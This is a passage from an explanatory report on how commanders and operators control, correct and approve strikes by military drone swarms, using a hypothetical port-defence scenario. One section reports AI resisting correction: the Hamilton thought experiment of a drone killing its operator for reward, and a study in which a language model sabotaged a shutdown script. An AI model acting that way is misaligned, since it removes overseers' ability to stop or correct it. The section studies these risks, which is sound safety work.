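Different crews therefore found the target and approved the shot. In the port's terms, the Super Hornet's crew did the analyst's work, while the custodian was both the operator and the holder of release authority. One advantage was that the custodian had a wide radar picture and no aircraft to fly. FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that humans gave four commands.

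Chappell did not say who had delegated the authority to the custodian, or whether the Super Hornet's crew could have stopped the missile. Boeing and the government have not released the full control scheme (Defense-Aerospace, 2025). The trial is good evidence that a custodian can pass a firing order to an uncrewed jet through such a chain, but it did not test judgment, because everyone at Woomera knew beforehand what the target was.

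Removing the pilot also changed the work on the ground. Sergeant James Howitt, who helped load the missile, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that he was used to working with a pilot and doing checks in the cockpit. On a crewed fighter, the pilot is one more person who can refuse to take off if something looks wrong.

A custodian may soon be responsible for more aircraft. In a trial that Boeing (2025) announced in June, one operator on an E-7A controlled two Ghost Bats in flight and a simulated third. Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. If custodianship passes to fighter crews, they will hold release authority for several aircraft while flying their own.

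### A new American command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring drone units now scattered across the American armed services under one headquarters led by a four-star officer. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working capability by 1 October. The planning team, which Hegseth named Project Agincourt, had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics.

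Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which in American usage normally means the power to train people and buy equipment, as the Army or Navy does. Authority over a strike is separate. The approved mission is to work with the forces and industry to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems and "deliver persistent combat power". It does not specify whether the new commander would direct drones in battle or supply them to the regional commanders who direct operations now. If the command only supplies them, the port's commander would get drones and trained operators from one four-star officer and orders on the use of force from another. The two officers could disagree, for instance if the new command standardised an approval procedure that the regional commander found too slow.

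Creating a new combatant command requires a law. The planners must confer with Congress by 31 December. If no legislation follows, the defence secretary, Hegseth, "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to their memo. Like the port's commander, he can delegate only the authority he already has.

### Two operators, one team

Suppose the port grows busier and the commander adds a second operator. One operator sends a drone north after an intruder while the other orders it south to cover the harbour mouth. If the drone obeys whichever order came last, it may turn back and forth until one operator gives up. Radio delay makes this worse because orders can arrive out of sequence.

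Teams usually avoid conflicting orders by giving each drone one controller at a time. *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024) describes such a system for operators who explore an area with separate groups of robots. An operator who needs more robots sends a request to a colleague. If the colleague accepts, some of the colleague's robots move to the operator's group, travelling along a chain of other robots that relays messages between the two operators.

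Miyauchi tested the system with 52 people, who worked in pairs on simulated tasks and saw only their own robot's surroundings. Being able to exchange robots encouraged them to switch between working alone and working together as the situation changed. It also reduced the energy the swarm used, although participants reported a slightly higher workload. In further simulations, the method worked with up to six operators and 144 robots. The robots were unarmed and moved on the ground, so the study helps explain how operators can share robots but not how they would handle disputes over the use of force.

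Exchange by consent could also fail in the port if the operator with drones to spare is too busy to answer the request. A commander would probably want the duty officer to be able to move drones between operators without waiting for agreement.

Orders about force need a stricter rule than orders about routes. If one person approves a strike and another stops it, the stop order should take precedence, regardless of rank or which message arrives first. The drone also has to store the stop order so that a delayed approval does not trigger the attack a few seconds later. Two operators who disagree about a route can take the question to the duty officer.

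Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich of the German Aerospace Center make "unified command authority" part of their definition of a swarm in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (2026). They compare a central command post that directs every vehicle with drones that coordinate among themselves, and with mixtures of the two. They conclude that central control with backups is better than the alternatives on every measure, but their own table contradicts this. Even with backups, central control is rated only medium for fault tolerance and robust communications, while the alternatives are rated high on both. The ratings summarise trends in earlier studies, not new measurements.

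Their case is stronger on human oversight. With one command post, a supervisor can see what the team is doing and change it from a single place, and it is clear who decided what. They also argue that keeping a human in the loop is virtually impossible when control is fully decentralised. Swarmer's crews seem to have found a middle way, if the accounts of operator approval are right, because the drones divide the work among themselves while a person decides whether to attack.

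### Handing over the watch

When one operator takes over from another at the end of a shift, with twelve drones still in the air, there is a danger that each will briefly think the other is in charge. Pilots who share a cockpit deal with this by speaking aloud as one offers control, the other accepts it, and the first confirms. The port's operators could do the same, with the outgoing operator keeping authority until the incoming one has accepted it.

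The new operator also takes over unfinished work. One drone may have a failing battery, another may be following an intruder, and the previous operator may have approved a strike that has not yet happened. The map will show the drones but not necessarily the reason for that approval. A cautious rule is to suspend unused strike approvals at handover until the new operator confirms them. Confirming them takes a few seconds, so a commander might forbid handovers during an attack.

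In the Ghost Bat trial, the E-7A operator took custodianship after take-off in a planned handover. Unplanned handovers are harder. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich recommend a second command post that takes over automatically if the main one fails. Software can switch the radio links instantly, but it does not give the person at the second post permission to strike. Unless the commander has named that person beforehand, the backup crew can steer the drones but cannot approve what they do.

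### When a superior steps in

A duty officer who overrules the operator to prevent a strike is only using a power that everyone on the watch already has. The case is harder when the operator has refused a strike and the duty officer orders it. The duty officer may know something the operator does not, such as a warning from intelligence that the aircraft is hostile. But the operator may have just seen a person move into the area where the wreckage would fall.

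If the operator gives that as the reason for the refusal, the refusal counts as a stop, and only someone with authority over that strike may lift it. The duty officer should have to watch the same video before approving the strike under their own login, so that nobody later mistakes the decision for the operator's. If time allows, the commander can settle the matter. A superior's order does not make an unlawful strike lawful, and the operator must refuse an order that is clearly illegal.

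Frequent overrides cause a different problem. A superior who can watch every drone's video from headquarters will be tempted to give orders about routes as well as strikes, and the operator then starts waiting for instructions. To guard against this, the commander and duty officer in the table send corrections through the operator, who at least knows what everyone has asked the drones to do.

### One pilot, one drone: the civil rule

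American civil aviation divides authority much more simply. Under section 107.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), nobody may fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one small drone at the same time. The remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, as a pilot on board would be, according to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. Anyone who wants to fly a swarm needs a waiver. The rule does not bind the military, but it shows how regulators avoid conflicting orders when they can, by giving each aircraft one commander who has no other aircraft to command.

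In August 2025 the FAA proposed a different arrangement for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposed rules, called Part 108, would let qualified companies make such flights without a separate waiver for each case, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The law required a final version by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the rule since 10 July and still had it on 3 December. The roles in the proposal could still change.

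In Part 108, "operator" usually means a company, not the person at the controls. The company must appoint an operations supervisor, whom the FAA calls "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of all its drones (quoted by the Pilot Institute). The supervisor must also ensure that staff training is adequate, according to the trade publisher Autonomy Global (2025). AirData, which sells software for drone fleets, says a flight coordinator watches flights as they happen, intervenes when necessary and may oversee several aircraft at once.

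The supervisor resembles the port's commander, and the coordinator resembles the port's operator, but without weapons. The overall duty to comply moves from the pilot to the company. According to a guide by SkyTrade, a company would need a flight coordinator only if the drone manufacturer's operating instructions require one. If that provision survives, some drones could fly with nobody assigned to watch them and step in, because a manufacturer that has never seen the route decided a coordinator wasn't needed.

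## How does a commander correct drones that are already acting?

A civil flight coordinator and the port's operator both watch flights and step in when something goes wrong. They can step in lightly, by changing what the whole team treats as urgent, or heavily, by ordering an aircraft down. The commander decides beforehand which corrections the operator may make alone, and during the watch sends any others through the operator.

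### From a nudge to a full stop

| Correction | Example at the port | What the operator must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a priority | Search the harbour mouth before the docks | What the drones will put off | The docks go unwatched for longer than expected |
| Move a boundary | Add the outer anchorage to the guarded area | Whether there are enough drones and battery charge | The same drones visit every place less often |
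| Reassign a drone | Send drone 4 to the harbour mouth | Its position, battery and present task | Nobody takes over its old task |
| Forbid an action | No drone may follow crewed aircraft | How the software recognises the forbidden case | The software mislabels an aircraft, or the ban outlasts its reason |
| Take manual control | Fly drone 7 round a crane | Its heading, its camera view and the radio delay | The operator loses track of the other eleven |
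| Recall | Bring drone 7 home | The route, and which other drones are landing | The route crosses a helicopter's path |
| Stop | Every drone holds where it is | What "stop" means for this type of aircraft | A hovering drone blocks a flight path, or a falling one hits somebody |

*The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) shows how the two lightest corrections could work on a long patrol. The software keeps a map on which a signal builds up at every unwatched spot until a passing drone clears it. Each drone that takes off heads for places where the signal is strong. The operator can add an area to the map, which starts the signal there, or erase an area, which removes it. The operator can also add a large amount of signal at one spot to draw drones towards it. The operator never has to choose a drone or a route, but cannot be sure which drone will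 come, or when.

The effect of an order to stop depends on the type of aircraft. A quadcopter can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so the closest it can get to stopping is circling. If the commander cuts the motors, a quadcopter falls on whatever is below it, while a fixed-wing aircraft glides on and comes down further away.

### One correction, from first doubt to last check

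Suppose drone 7 has been following a slow aircraft along the eastern quay for two minutes. The software has labelled the aircraft "unknown", but it is a police helicopter.

Before correcting a drone, the operator has to notice that it needs correcting. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much pilots know about a fleet at a given moment. Six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. Three times in each session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped working automatically and why. The average score for knowledge of the drones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Six pilots are too few for exact figures, and the larger fleets also had more GPS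 faults, but the pilots' own accounts fit the lower scores. They said that with 15 drones they mostly left the aircraft alone and reacted to alerts. An operator working this way might not notice Drone 7, which has set off no alert because it is supposed to follow unknown aircraft.

Once the operator has seen the helicopter on video, they choose the level of correction. Flying drone 7 by hand would work, but it would take all of the operator's attention. In *FleetScape*, pilots could fly one drone manually while the rest carried on, and one pilot said he did so only when the autopilot could not solve the problem. A recall would leave the port with one fewer drone. A new route would be a smaller correction, but it wouldn't remove the cause, because any drone is allowed to follow any unknown aircraft. The operator therefore bans the whole team from following this aircraft and sends drone 7 back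 to its sector.

The order should identify the helicopter by its track number, because there may be two aircraft over the quay. The software then checks that the way back is clear and displays its interpretation of the order: "No drone follows track 31. Drone 7 returns to sector 7." De Cubber and Doroftei (2026), in *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*, recommend showing such a summary before anything moves. The commander can read it in a second or two and would be able to catch a wrong number.

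Next, the ban has to reach all twelve drones. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which robots bid for tasks and the best-placed ones get them. If the port's drones work like this and the operator only pulls drone 7 away, the software may offer the job again and send drone 8 to follow the helicopter. One drone is out of radio contact behind the cranes, so the console should show which drones have confirmed the ban.

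A confirmation shows only that the message arrived. To check that the correction worked, the operator watches the gap between drone 7 and the helicopter grow, then makes sure no other drone has moved in. The correction also needs a point at which it ends. In *FleetScape*, a drone that has finished a route drawn by the pilot goes back to automatic inspection at the nearest surface. A port drone that went back to its usual rules too early could start following the same helicopter again, so the ban should last until the helicopter has left.

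### Why moving one drone moves the others

Drones in a team plan around one another, so an order to one changes what the rest do. Saffre and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which two drones hover 100 metres apart and the operator tells them to reduce the gap to 50. Each accelerates at 10 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second. If they begin to brake only when they are 50 metres apart, each travels another *v*²/2*a* = 5 metres before it stops, where *v* is its speed and *a* its acceleration. They are now 40 metres apart, which is too close, so they back away, reach full speed by the time they are 50 metres apart, and stop at 60.

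The gap between the two drones keeps swinging between 40 and 60 metres. If the operator halves the drones' maximum acceleration, the swing widens to between 30 and 70 metres, even though the setting sounds gentler.

Two drones could avoid this by braking earlier, but Saffre and colleagues consider it almost impossible to calculate when to brake for dozens of drones that all push and pull on one another. Engineers can damp such swings without an exact calculation, though, and the researchers describe their own movement rules as ad hoc. They also simulated 37 drones, one of them piloted by a person. In an early version, the other 36 did not always respond to the piloted drone, and the swarm could break into isolated clusters. The researchers fixed this by making every other drone respond to the piloted one as well as to its two nearest neighbours.

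With that fix, manual control works quite differently from how it works in *FleetScape*. When the operator flies the leader of such a swarm round a crane, the whole formation shifts with it and may leave the harbour mouth uncovered. In *FleetScape*, the other drones continue their inspections and keep clear of the one under manual control. An operator who has forgotten which arrangement is in force could move twelve drones while trying to move one, which human-factors researchers call a mode error.

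An order to a group can also conflict with an order to one of its members. *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms* (Beal, 2012) proposes that the order to the smallest unit should take precedence, so the operator can correct one drone without rewriting the team's instructions. Taken literally, however, this rule would let an old order to that drone override a new order for the whole team to hold position. Orders to stop therefore need an exemption, as they do when two people give conflicting orders.

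### Steering the group by hand

The most direct way to correct a group is to steer it like a single aircraft. *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026) tested this with 14 people, who steered with an ordinary transmitter and by moving their upper bodies. Body motion cut the time to finish by 19.4 percent and gave straighter paths, but it was physically harder. The researchers detected no difference in accuracy, total workload or how well the swarm held together. Both methods require continuous steering, which the port's operator could do for a minute but not for a whole watch.

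*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) compared joystick steering with a few named commands. In virtual reality, 24 people herded a simulated flock of 25 into a pen using a helper that the flock avoided, as sheep avoid a dog. In one condition, they drove the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed a button for flank left, flank right, drive or stop, and the software worked out a path around the edge of the flock.

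In 90 seconds they penned about 20 of the 25 with the commands and about 10 with the joystick. They also rated the commands as less work, at 9.66 on a 21-point scale against 11.87 for the joystick. The researchers had expected the commands to help most when the flock was loose and straggling, but the results did not show that.

Although the commands doubled the score, only 14 of the 24 participants preferred them. The other ten preferred the joystick, one of them because they wanted to control the helper at all times. Asked for their ideal controls, 14 participants described a mixture of the two. That is reasonable, because the commands worked well only in situations the programmers had foreseen. One participant complained that the helper sometimes circled too tightly, and no button could change that. The study is good evidence that software with the right geometry built in beats a novice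 with a joystick. It is weaker evidence about a harbour full of cranes, because it involved no drones and its field was flat, with no obstacles or radio delay.

### Calling up a tactic by name

DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme took the idea of named commands much further. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes its hierarchy. The operator picks a tactic for several robots at once, such as scanning a building. The software breaks the tactic into simple actions, such as moving to a point, and algorithms on each robot carry those out.

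The controls for correcting drones differ between systems. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system in which one commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sends tactics to a dispatcher program, which passes them to the right vehicles. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a touchscreen on which the operator draws where the swarm should be, watches it gather there and then draws the next arrangement.

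Williamson and colleagues had the operator sketch a symbol for a tactic on a map. The software recognised the symbol and replaced it with an icon, which the operator could drag elsewhere or scribble over to delete. Drawing a loop around some of the robots limited the tactic to them, and drawing a closed line could create a no-go zone. The tactic did not start until the operator selected "Execute Now". The icon was blue while the tactic was under way, green if it succeeded and red if it failed.

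The researchers tested this in two field trials in mock towns. At the first, in 2020, up to 80 robots were available, but radio trouble delayed their reports and sometimes took robots offline just as the operator was giving them tasks, which no interface could make up for. At the second, in November 2021, the team had a better network and usually ran 40 aircraft and 20 ground robots, with close to 100 robots in stress tests. The operator kept command of them, though how much work this takes for one person is a separate question.

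About 45 visitors also tried the controls over the two trials. The software often misread their sketches because it had learned from the main operator's handwriting, and many visitors asked for buttons. Williamson and colleagues answer that each operator could train the software beforehand, and that buttons for every tactic would clutter the screen. That may be right for planning a search, but a large "hold" button would be better for an urgent correction because the software is less likely to misread it than a sketch.

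The trials also showed the value of a pause before an order takes effect. A second version of the interface, on an augmented-reality headset, sent a tactic as soon as the wearer finished drawing it in the air, with no chance to adjust it. "I drew at the wrong location. Now there's a tactic at my feet," one user said. People who gestured while talking could also set off commands by accident.

### Plain language and the Orchestrator challenge

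Sketches and buttons both require the operator to learn a vocabulary. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would remove this requirement. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American forces, launched the competition with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy (DIU, 2026). The software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is meant to turn a commander's spoken, typed or touched instructions into orders for a mixed fleet. Companies had until 25 January to apply. The work then proceeds in short stages, and a company that fails any stage is eliminated.

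Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* gives example orders from the guidance to companies. One places five craft in a slanting line. Another has them hold position, save battery and wait unless a threat crosses a named line. The second is more demanding because the software must keep checking that condition after the commander stops talking. The guidance also requires the software to work when the link is intermittent and to show operators accurately what they can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control".

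Ten months later, on 19 November, the department announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department named no winners and gave no figures on how often the software misunderstood an order. Breaking Defense had expected the stages to run for about six months from January, so the challenge has probably taken longer than planned.

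Speech is useful to troops whose hands and eyes are busy, but it is easy to misunderstand. If the port's operator says "leave that one alone", the software has to work out which aircraft "that one" is and whether the drones should stop following it or merely not attack it. De Cubber and Doroftei, of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, would reduce such misunderstandings by accepting only a fixed set of task types, such as observing or patrolling, and turning each sentence into one of them. They concede that the narrower the set, the less an operator can express. Their design is conceptual, and they have not tested it on users.

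The three approaches suit different corrections. Plain language is good for a new task with several conditions, if the commander has time to check the software's version of the order. Named tactics are faster for actions the unit has practised. Hand steering is still useful when one drone is in a situation nobody planned for.

### Checking an order before the aircraft carries it out

Operators make mistakes too, especially when they can't see what is behind the drone. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the drone treat every instruction as a request. The software interprets a spoken word, gesture or click and estimates how likely its interpretation is to be correct. It then predicts the drone's path and checks it against the terrain, the paths of nearby drones, the drone's limits and the age of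 its data. If the path is unsafe, the software shortens it along the same line until it is safe, or rejects the request if no length is safe. The checks continue as the drone moves, and it stops and hovers if it is about to cross a limit.

Each request moves the drone only a short way. In the examples, "go right" moves it at most one metre, inside a sphere of five metres around its starting point. The centre of the sphere moves with each new command, so the sphere doesn't limit the total distance over several commands. Thirty requests could take a drone thirty metres if each one passed the checks.

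Nelson and colleagues tried the model with one operator and one simulated drone, which halted or shortened its movements when obstacles appeared. They have not yet accounted for wind, GPS drift or radio delay, or tested a group of drones, where shortening one drone's movement could spoil a manoeuvre that depended on it.

The voice control software recognises only a short list of phrases and discards anything that doesn't match. Discarding a muffled "go forward" is safe because no movement starts, but if the software discards a muffled "stop", the drone keeps flying. It would be better to require high confidence before starting a movement and much less before halting one.

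### When may software overrule the person?

It is hard to decide what should happen when the check conflicts with the operator's order. In Beal's design, vehicles put their own safety first and follow orders only when doing so is safe. A neglected or badly commanded vehicle may then achieve little, but it will not crash. This is a sensible priority for an ocean survey.

A military commander may want drones to obey orders that break the rules about keeping a safe distance. If an explosive drone is seconds from a tanker, the right order could be to fly a port drone straight into its path. Software that blocked this order would lose the ship to save a cheap drone. But an operator under such pressure is also more likely to pick the wrong drone.

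Airliner manufacturers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to override the flight computers' limits. In normal operation, Airbus's computers keep the aircraft within fixed limits however hard the pilot pulls. On the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near the limit, but a pilot can exceed it by using more force. Both approaches have long safety records, so neither is obviously wrong.

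The disagreement is partly about who knows more. Software usually has better information about distances, speeds and the other drones' plans, but the operator knows what the manoeuvre is for. A sensible division would let the operator use a separate, deliberate action to override a check that protects only the drone, but would not let them override a check that keeps it away from a crewed helicopter. The commander would have to settle this before the watch, as with the block on strikes outside the boundary.

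Altering an order is in some ways riskier than refusing it. An operator whose order is rejected can try something else. If the software shortens a 40-metre move to 15 metres without notifying the operator, the operator may wrongly believe that the drone now blocks the channel. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in DIU's announcement that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. By that standard, software may change an order only if it shows the operator what it changed.

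### Could a learning system come to resist correction?

The US Air Force did not run a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator. News outlets around the world reported in June 2023 that it had, but the story was a thought experiment.

The story came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the service's chief of AI test and operations, who told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but its human operator sometimes refused permission. The drone killed the operator to get its points. After its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the Air Force had never run the experiment, though he still thought the outcome plausible.

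The reasoning does apply to one kind of software, which is trained by reinforcement learning. Such a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring the most reward. If being stopped reduces its reward, and the program can affect whether it is stopped, training may favour actions that prevent the stop, even if the program has no malice or wish to survive.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for a solution to this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They imagined a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. After enough of these interruptions, the robot may learn to stay indoors even on dry days. Orseau and Armstrong call a learning program safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without them.

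Whether a program meets this standard depends on how it values its actions. A common method, Q-learning, values an action by the reward *r* it brings plus the value of the best action available next:

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ ranges over the possible next actions, *Q* is the program's current estimate of their value, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. An interruption changes what the robot does next, but not the best action it could have taken, so the interruption does not enter the calculation. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa prevents this.

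The proof for Q-learning assumes that the world has a finite number of situations, that the program can always tell which one it is in, and that it can always get back from one to another. The program must keep trying every action for ever, and interruptions must sometimes fail to take effect, although these failures can become steadily rarer. A real drone sees only part of the harbour and cannot return from a crash. The result also covers only interruptions that temporarily replace the program's own choice of action, so it does not cover a weapon that will not fire without consent, as in Hamilton's story. In that case the program needs consent to earn its reward, and it may learn to get round the requirement.

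El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues showed in 2017 that programs learning side by side can also learn from one another's interruptions, so interruptions that are safe for a single learner may not be safe for a group. One remedy they propose is for the programs to detect interruptions and exclude the affected experience from their training.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) takes another approach, describing a robot that has a reason to accept being switched off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Its objective is to do what is good for the person, but it is uncertain how good the action would be, a value called *U*. Acting is worth the average of *U*, and switching off is worth zero. If the person knows *U* and allows only good actions, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the value of acting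 or switching off.

Suppose a port drone estimates a 70 percent chance that an intruder is hostile. A strike is worth +10 if the intruder is hostile and −10 if it is not. Striking at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, while waiting for a perfect operator is worth 7. If the operator misjudges hostile and non-hostile intruders with the same probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, which falls below 4 once the operator errs more than 30 percent of the time. If the drone is certain that the intruder is hostile, it gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect operator.

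The game therefore supports human control only while the machine is unsure and the person is reasonably reliable. It also leaves out any harm caused by delay and assumes the machine is trying to serve the person. Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine with a mistaken model of what people want can still ignore an order to shut down.

Some evidence comes from real software, though not from drones. In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut them down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in their tests when the instructions clearly gave the shutdown priority over the task. Conflicting instructions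 may therefore explain much of the resistance. The problem would still matter for an Orchestrator built on a language model, because conflicting instructions are common on a battlefield.

The drones at the port are unlikely to learn to evade stop orders during a watch if their developers retrain the software between missions, as in Ukraine. The greater risk is that they have already learned to do so in training. Engineers can guard against this by having stop orders carried out by the flight controller, a simpler program that keeps the aircraft level and that the learned software cannot alter. This safeguard would not help if a drone had learned to fly behind the cranes, where stop orders can't reach it.

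## Which actions wait for approval, and how is approval given?

A correction changes what the port's drones are already doing, but a strike needs approval before it begins. Other actions, such as jamming an intruder's radio link or flying low over a quay, are usually harmless but sometimes dangerous. If these actions always needed approval, the operator would do little except review requests, so the commander needs a way to require approval only in conditions that make them dangerous.

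### How a team enters a restricted state

In a restricted state, the team holds listed actions until a person approves each one. The restriction can cover one drone, part of the harbour or the whole team, and all other actions remain available. For example, a drone waiting for approval to strike or jam can still follow an intruder while somebody decides what to do.

The simplest way to make drones wait for approval is to order them to. For example, if the police are about to launch a helicopter, the commander can announce that for the next hour no drone may jam a signal or climb above 50 metres without approval.

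A restriction tied to a place can take effect without an announcement. The commander marks the ferry terminal and the docks on the map beforehand, and a drone that crosses the line must get approval for things it could do freely over open water. The restricted area can also move, for example with a friendly patrol boat. The rules for crossing the same line may differ between drones. *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, by Cullen, Karafili and colleagues, describes a flood-relief scenario in which two drones from different countries have to cross a no-fly zone to search for a crashed aircrew. One may cross without approval if the zone exists mainly to protect local people and the task is important enough, while the other needs authorisation from a senior officer of its own country.

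Doubt about identity is harder to turn into a rule. A drone could be required to ask whenever its software is less than, say, 95 percent confident in a label. But such estimates become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data, as Grosvenor and colleagues point out, so the software may give an unfamiliar aircraft a wrong label with high confidence. It is also useful to have the drone ask when its sensors disagree, for example when the camera software identifies a quadcopter but the radar return suggests something much larger.

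A fault should also restrict what a drone may do. If its reported position jumps 200 metres in a second, the drone may be over the docks when its software places it over water, so it should hold off on any action that depends on location. A blocked camera or an out-of-date copy of the rules calls for similar caution. A lost radio link needs separate rules, because the drone can't request approval from the operator.

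Software can safely impose a restricted state by itself, but lifting one takes more care. If a drone flies along the edge of the docks, its permissions could switch on and off several times a minute. Engineers can prevent this by restoring permissions only when the drone is, say, 50 metres clear of the edge. After a fault or a doubtful identification, a person should check the situation before lifting the restriction.

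The commander also has to decide what happens to a strike already under way when the restriction begins. American air defenders have two orders for this. "Cease fire" means crews start no new engagements but let missiles in flight continue. "Hold fire" means they also stop the missiles in flight, if they can.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defenders have long used three standard conditions to tell crews when they may fire:

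- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: crews may fire at any target they have not identified as friendly.

Weapons tight and weapons free differ in whether a crew may shoot at unknown aircraft. If a quadcopter crosses the port's boundary and nobody can tell whose it is, a crew at weapons tight must wait, while a crew at weapons free may shoot. A surveyor's drone that strays into the harbour is therefore much safer under weapons tight.

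The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory on protecting airfields, explains that the commander responsible for air defence in an area may pass the power to set the condition down to the tactical level. The right of self-defence applies under every condition, but it may or may not extend to defending others. If an explosive drone heads for a tanker while the port is at weapons hold, the operator needs to know whether the standing instructions treat defending the tanker as self-defence.

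These conditions govern which targets a crew may attack, not whether a person must approve each shot. A crew at weapons free can still decide every shot by hand, and a machine at weapons tight could fire without approval once its software had labelled something hostile. A drone team therefore needs a separate setting for human approval. The port's drones normally work at weapons tight, with a person approving each strike. The commander must also specify who or what can identify an aircraft as hostile, because weapons tight gives little protection if one program's label is enough.

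### One request, from proposal to release

Suppose drone 4 is following track 52, a quadcopter that has passed the breakwater. The quadcopter is 900 metres from a tanker and flying straight towards it at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in a minute. Drone 4 sends a request to strike track 52 over open water within the next 40 seconds.

The console shows the operator live video, the quadcopter's path since the first detection, the age of the data and the area where wreckage would fall. It also shows the label "hostile" and the reasons for it. The order in which the video and the label appear can affect the operator's decision. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2001, people who judged a scene before seeing the software's answer tended to stick to their own view, even when the software did better. People who saw both at once tended to rely on the software too much. Neither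 order is ideal, but for a strike there is a good case for showing the video first, because the operator's check adds little if they merely copy the software's label.

The operator then checks the quadcopter's identity. The sensor analyst sees a cylinder slung under it. It is not broadcasting the identification signal that American civil drones normally have to send, and the planner's list has no survey permit for today. Next, the operator checks whether the rules allow a strike. The port is at weapons tight, the target is an uncrewed aircraft over open water, and the commander has delegated such strikes to the operator. Software can do most of this rules check and display the result.

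The operator can now approve the strike, refuse it or ask for more information. If the operator refuses, drone 4 keeps following the quadcopter. Getting more information might mean sending drone 6 to film the quadcopter from below, but the quadcopter travels another 15 metres every second while the operator waits. If the operator does nothing, the request expires and no strike takes place.

If the operator approves, the system lets drone 4 strike track 52 over open water in the time remaining. The permission ends if the quadcopter turns towards the docks, or if drone 4 misses and the operator has not allowed a second attempt. It does not allow drone 6 to join in, or drone 4 to attack another quadcopter behind the first.

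The screen has to show everything that an approval would release. In a simulator experiment that Olson and Sarter published in 2001, airline pilots under time pressure often consented to an automated proposal without noticing conflicts in it, especially when the automation did more than they expected. A port operator could make the same mistake if a button marked "strike" also sent two other drones over the docks to record the result.

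The system logs the request, what the operator could see, the answer, the time and the login. It should also log refusals and requests that expired unanswered. If the operator refuses nine requests out of ten, the commander can see that the drones send requests too often or that the software labels aircraft badly.

### What an approval must state

The Pentagon has traditionally limited autonomous weapons by the class of target, the size of the search area and the length of the search, according to Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. Work is a former US deputy secretary of defence. An approval for a drone team needs these three limits and a few more:

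- the target, by track number, or the class of target, described closely enough for another person to apply it
- the area in which the strike may take place, including any height limit
- the number of drones that may take part and the number of attempts each may make
- the time at which the permission starts and the time at which it expires
- the person who gave it and everyone who can revoke it

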